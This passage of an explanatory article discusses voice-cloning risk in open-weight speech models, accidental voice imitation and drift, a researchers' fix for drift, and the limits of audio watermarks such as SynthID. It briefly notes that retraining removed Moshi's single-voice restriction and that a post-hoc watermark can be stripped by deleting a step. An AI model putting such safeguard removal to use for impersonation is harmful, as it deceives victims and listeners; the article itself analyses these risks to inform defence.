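Withholding an encoder also does less to prevent misuse when other voice-cloning tools are available. Kyutai itself released one in January 2026, a small text-to-speech model called Pocket TTS that runs on an ordinary processor. Kyutai advertises it as offering "any voice you like", and by May it supported six languages. Someone who wants to fake a voice message can therefore use Pocket TTS instead of retraining Moshi. Moshi's fixed voice still helps prevent accidental imitation, because people who want an ordinary assistant have no reason to remove it.

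Kyutai also released Unmute, an open-source system that is better protected than Moshi against accidental imitation, in July 2025. Unmute is a cascaded system that adds speech recognition and text-to-speech to any text model, so a developer who cares more about keeping to one voice than about fast, expressive replies could choose it over Moshi.

### What outsiders can repair

Open weights also let outsiders study and fix faults that only the developer could fix in a closed model. Kyutai's count of voice mismatches, the test of how much of the user's voice Moshi retains, and the measurements of drift over ten minutes all come from open models. No comparable public evidence exists for GPT-4o, Gemini, Nova Sonic or Grok.

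Kim and colleagues, most of them at Seoul National University, also developed a fix for drift. They had each model generate its own training examples, so they did not need a collection of recorded conversations. The model spoke in short segments, and the researchers restarted it before each one with a written summary of the conversation so far, so that its voice and speech were still good. They then joined five segments into a conversation of about ten minutes and trained a second copy of the model to behave the same way without the restarts.

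They trained only a small set of added weights for each model, using 400 such conversations, or about 67 hours of audio. Together with their compressed context, this reduced the decline in speech content and voice consistency by 71% to 96% across the three models. The method also saves memory by cutting the growth of the stored conversation by more than 90%, which gives people who run these models a practical reason to adopt it.

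Open weights probably do more good than harm for accidental imitation and drift, since users want the fault fixed and outsiders can help fix it. The balance is less favourable for deliberate impersonation. Cloning tools were already easy to find, but a model like PersonaPlex can hold a live conversation in the copied voice, which is more convincing than a recorded message when the victim asks a question.

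### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a developer adds to generated audio, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software. It helps show afterwards that a recording is synthetic, whereas a voice classifier is meant to stop the wrong voice while the model is speaking. If GPT-Live accidentally began imitating a user's voice, the watermark would not shorten the imitation or make it less convincing to listeners.

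On 31 July 2026, about three weeks after launching GPT-Live, OpenAI announced that it had added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to "supported audio" that GPT-Live generates through ChatGPT Voice and the API. OpenAI's public verification tool can now check supported audio files for marks showing that they came from the company's systems. Developers and organisations can also run the check from their own software. Google very likely uses SynthID in its own speech models too, although it doesn't mention a watermark in either of the model cards in the table.

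Suppose a clip circulates in which Ana appears to insult a customer, and she denies it. If OpenAI's tool finds a watermark, she has good evidence that at least part of the clip came from an OpenAI model. This would help her whether a fraudster made the clip or somebody recorded a model accidentally imitating her on a shared call.

If the tool finds nothing, the result doesn't help Ana, but it also doesn't show that Ana said the words. The clip might be genuine. It might also come from another company's model, or from an OpenAI model whose audio had no watermark or had lost it. GPT-Live audio from before 31 July may have no watermark. Anyone who treats a negative result as proof that the clip is genuine could seriously harm Ana.

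A positive result identifies only the system that generated the audio. The watermark would be the same on a reply in the preset voice and one in Ana's voice, so an investigator would need a separate speaker comparison to establish that the clip imitates Ana. The watermark also doesn't show whether the clip is a false statement or an accurate translation of something Ana did say. If someone inserts one generated sentence into a genuine recording, the investigator needs to know which part has the watermark, and OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether the tool can locate it.

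Amazon describes the watermark in Nova Sonic's speech as robust and nearly imperceptible. In its 2025 report, Amazon said it planned to let the public check for the watermark through an API after launch, and that it regularly audits whether the watermark survives changes to the audio. These changes might include compression, transmission over a phone line, or playback through a loudspeaker into another microphone. Amazon does not report how often the watermark survives each change, and OpenAI's July announcement gives no error rates for its tool. Missed watermarks and false detections both matter to someone in Ana's position, because a detector that often misses the watermark is little help, and one that finds watermarks in genuine recordings would let people disown things they really said.

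If a separate program adds a watermark after an open-weight model generates speech, users can remove the watermark as easily as a classifier, by deleting that step. A developer could instead train the model to generate speech that already contains the watermark. That would stop casual users from removing it, but further training might erase it, much as NVIDIA's training removed Moshi's restriction to a single voice.
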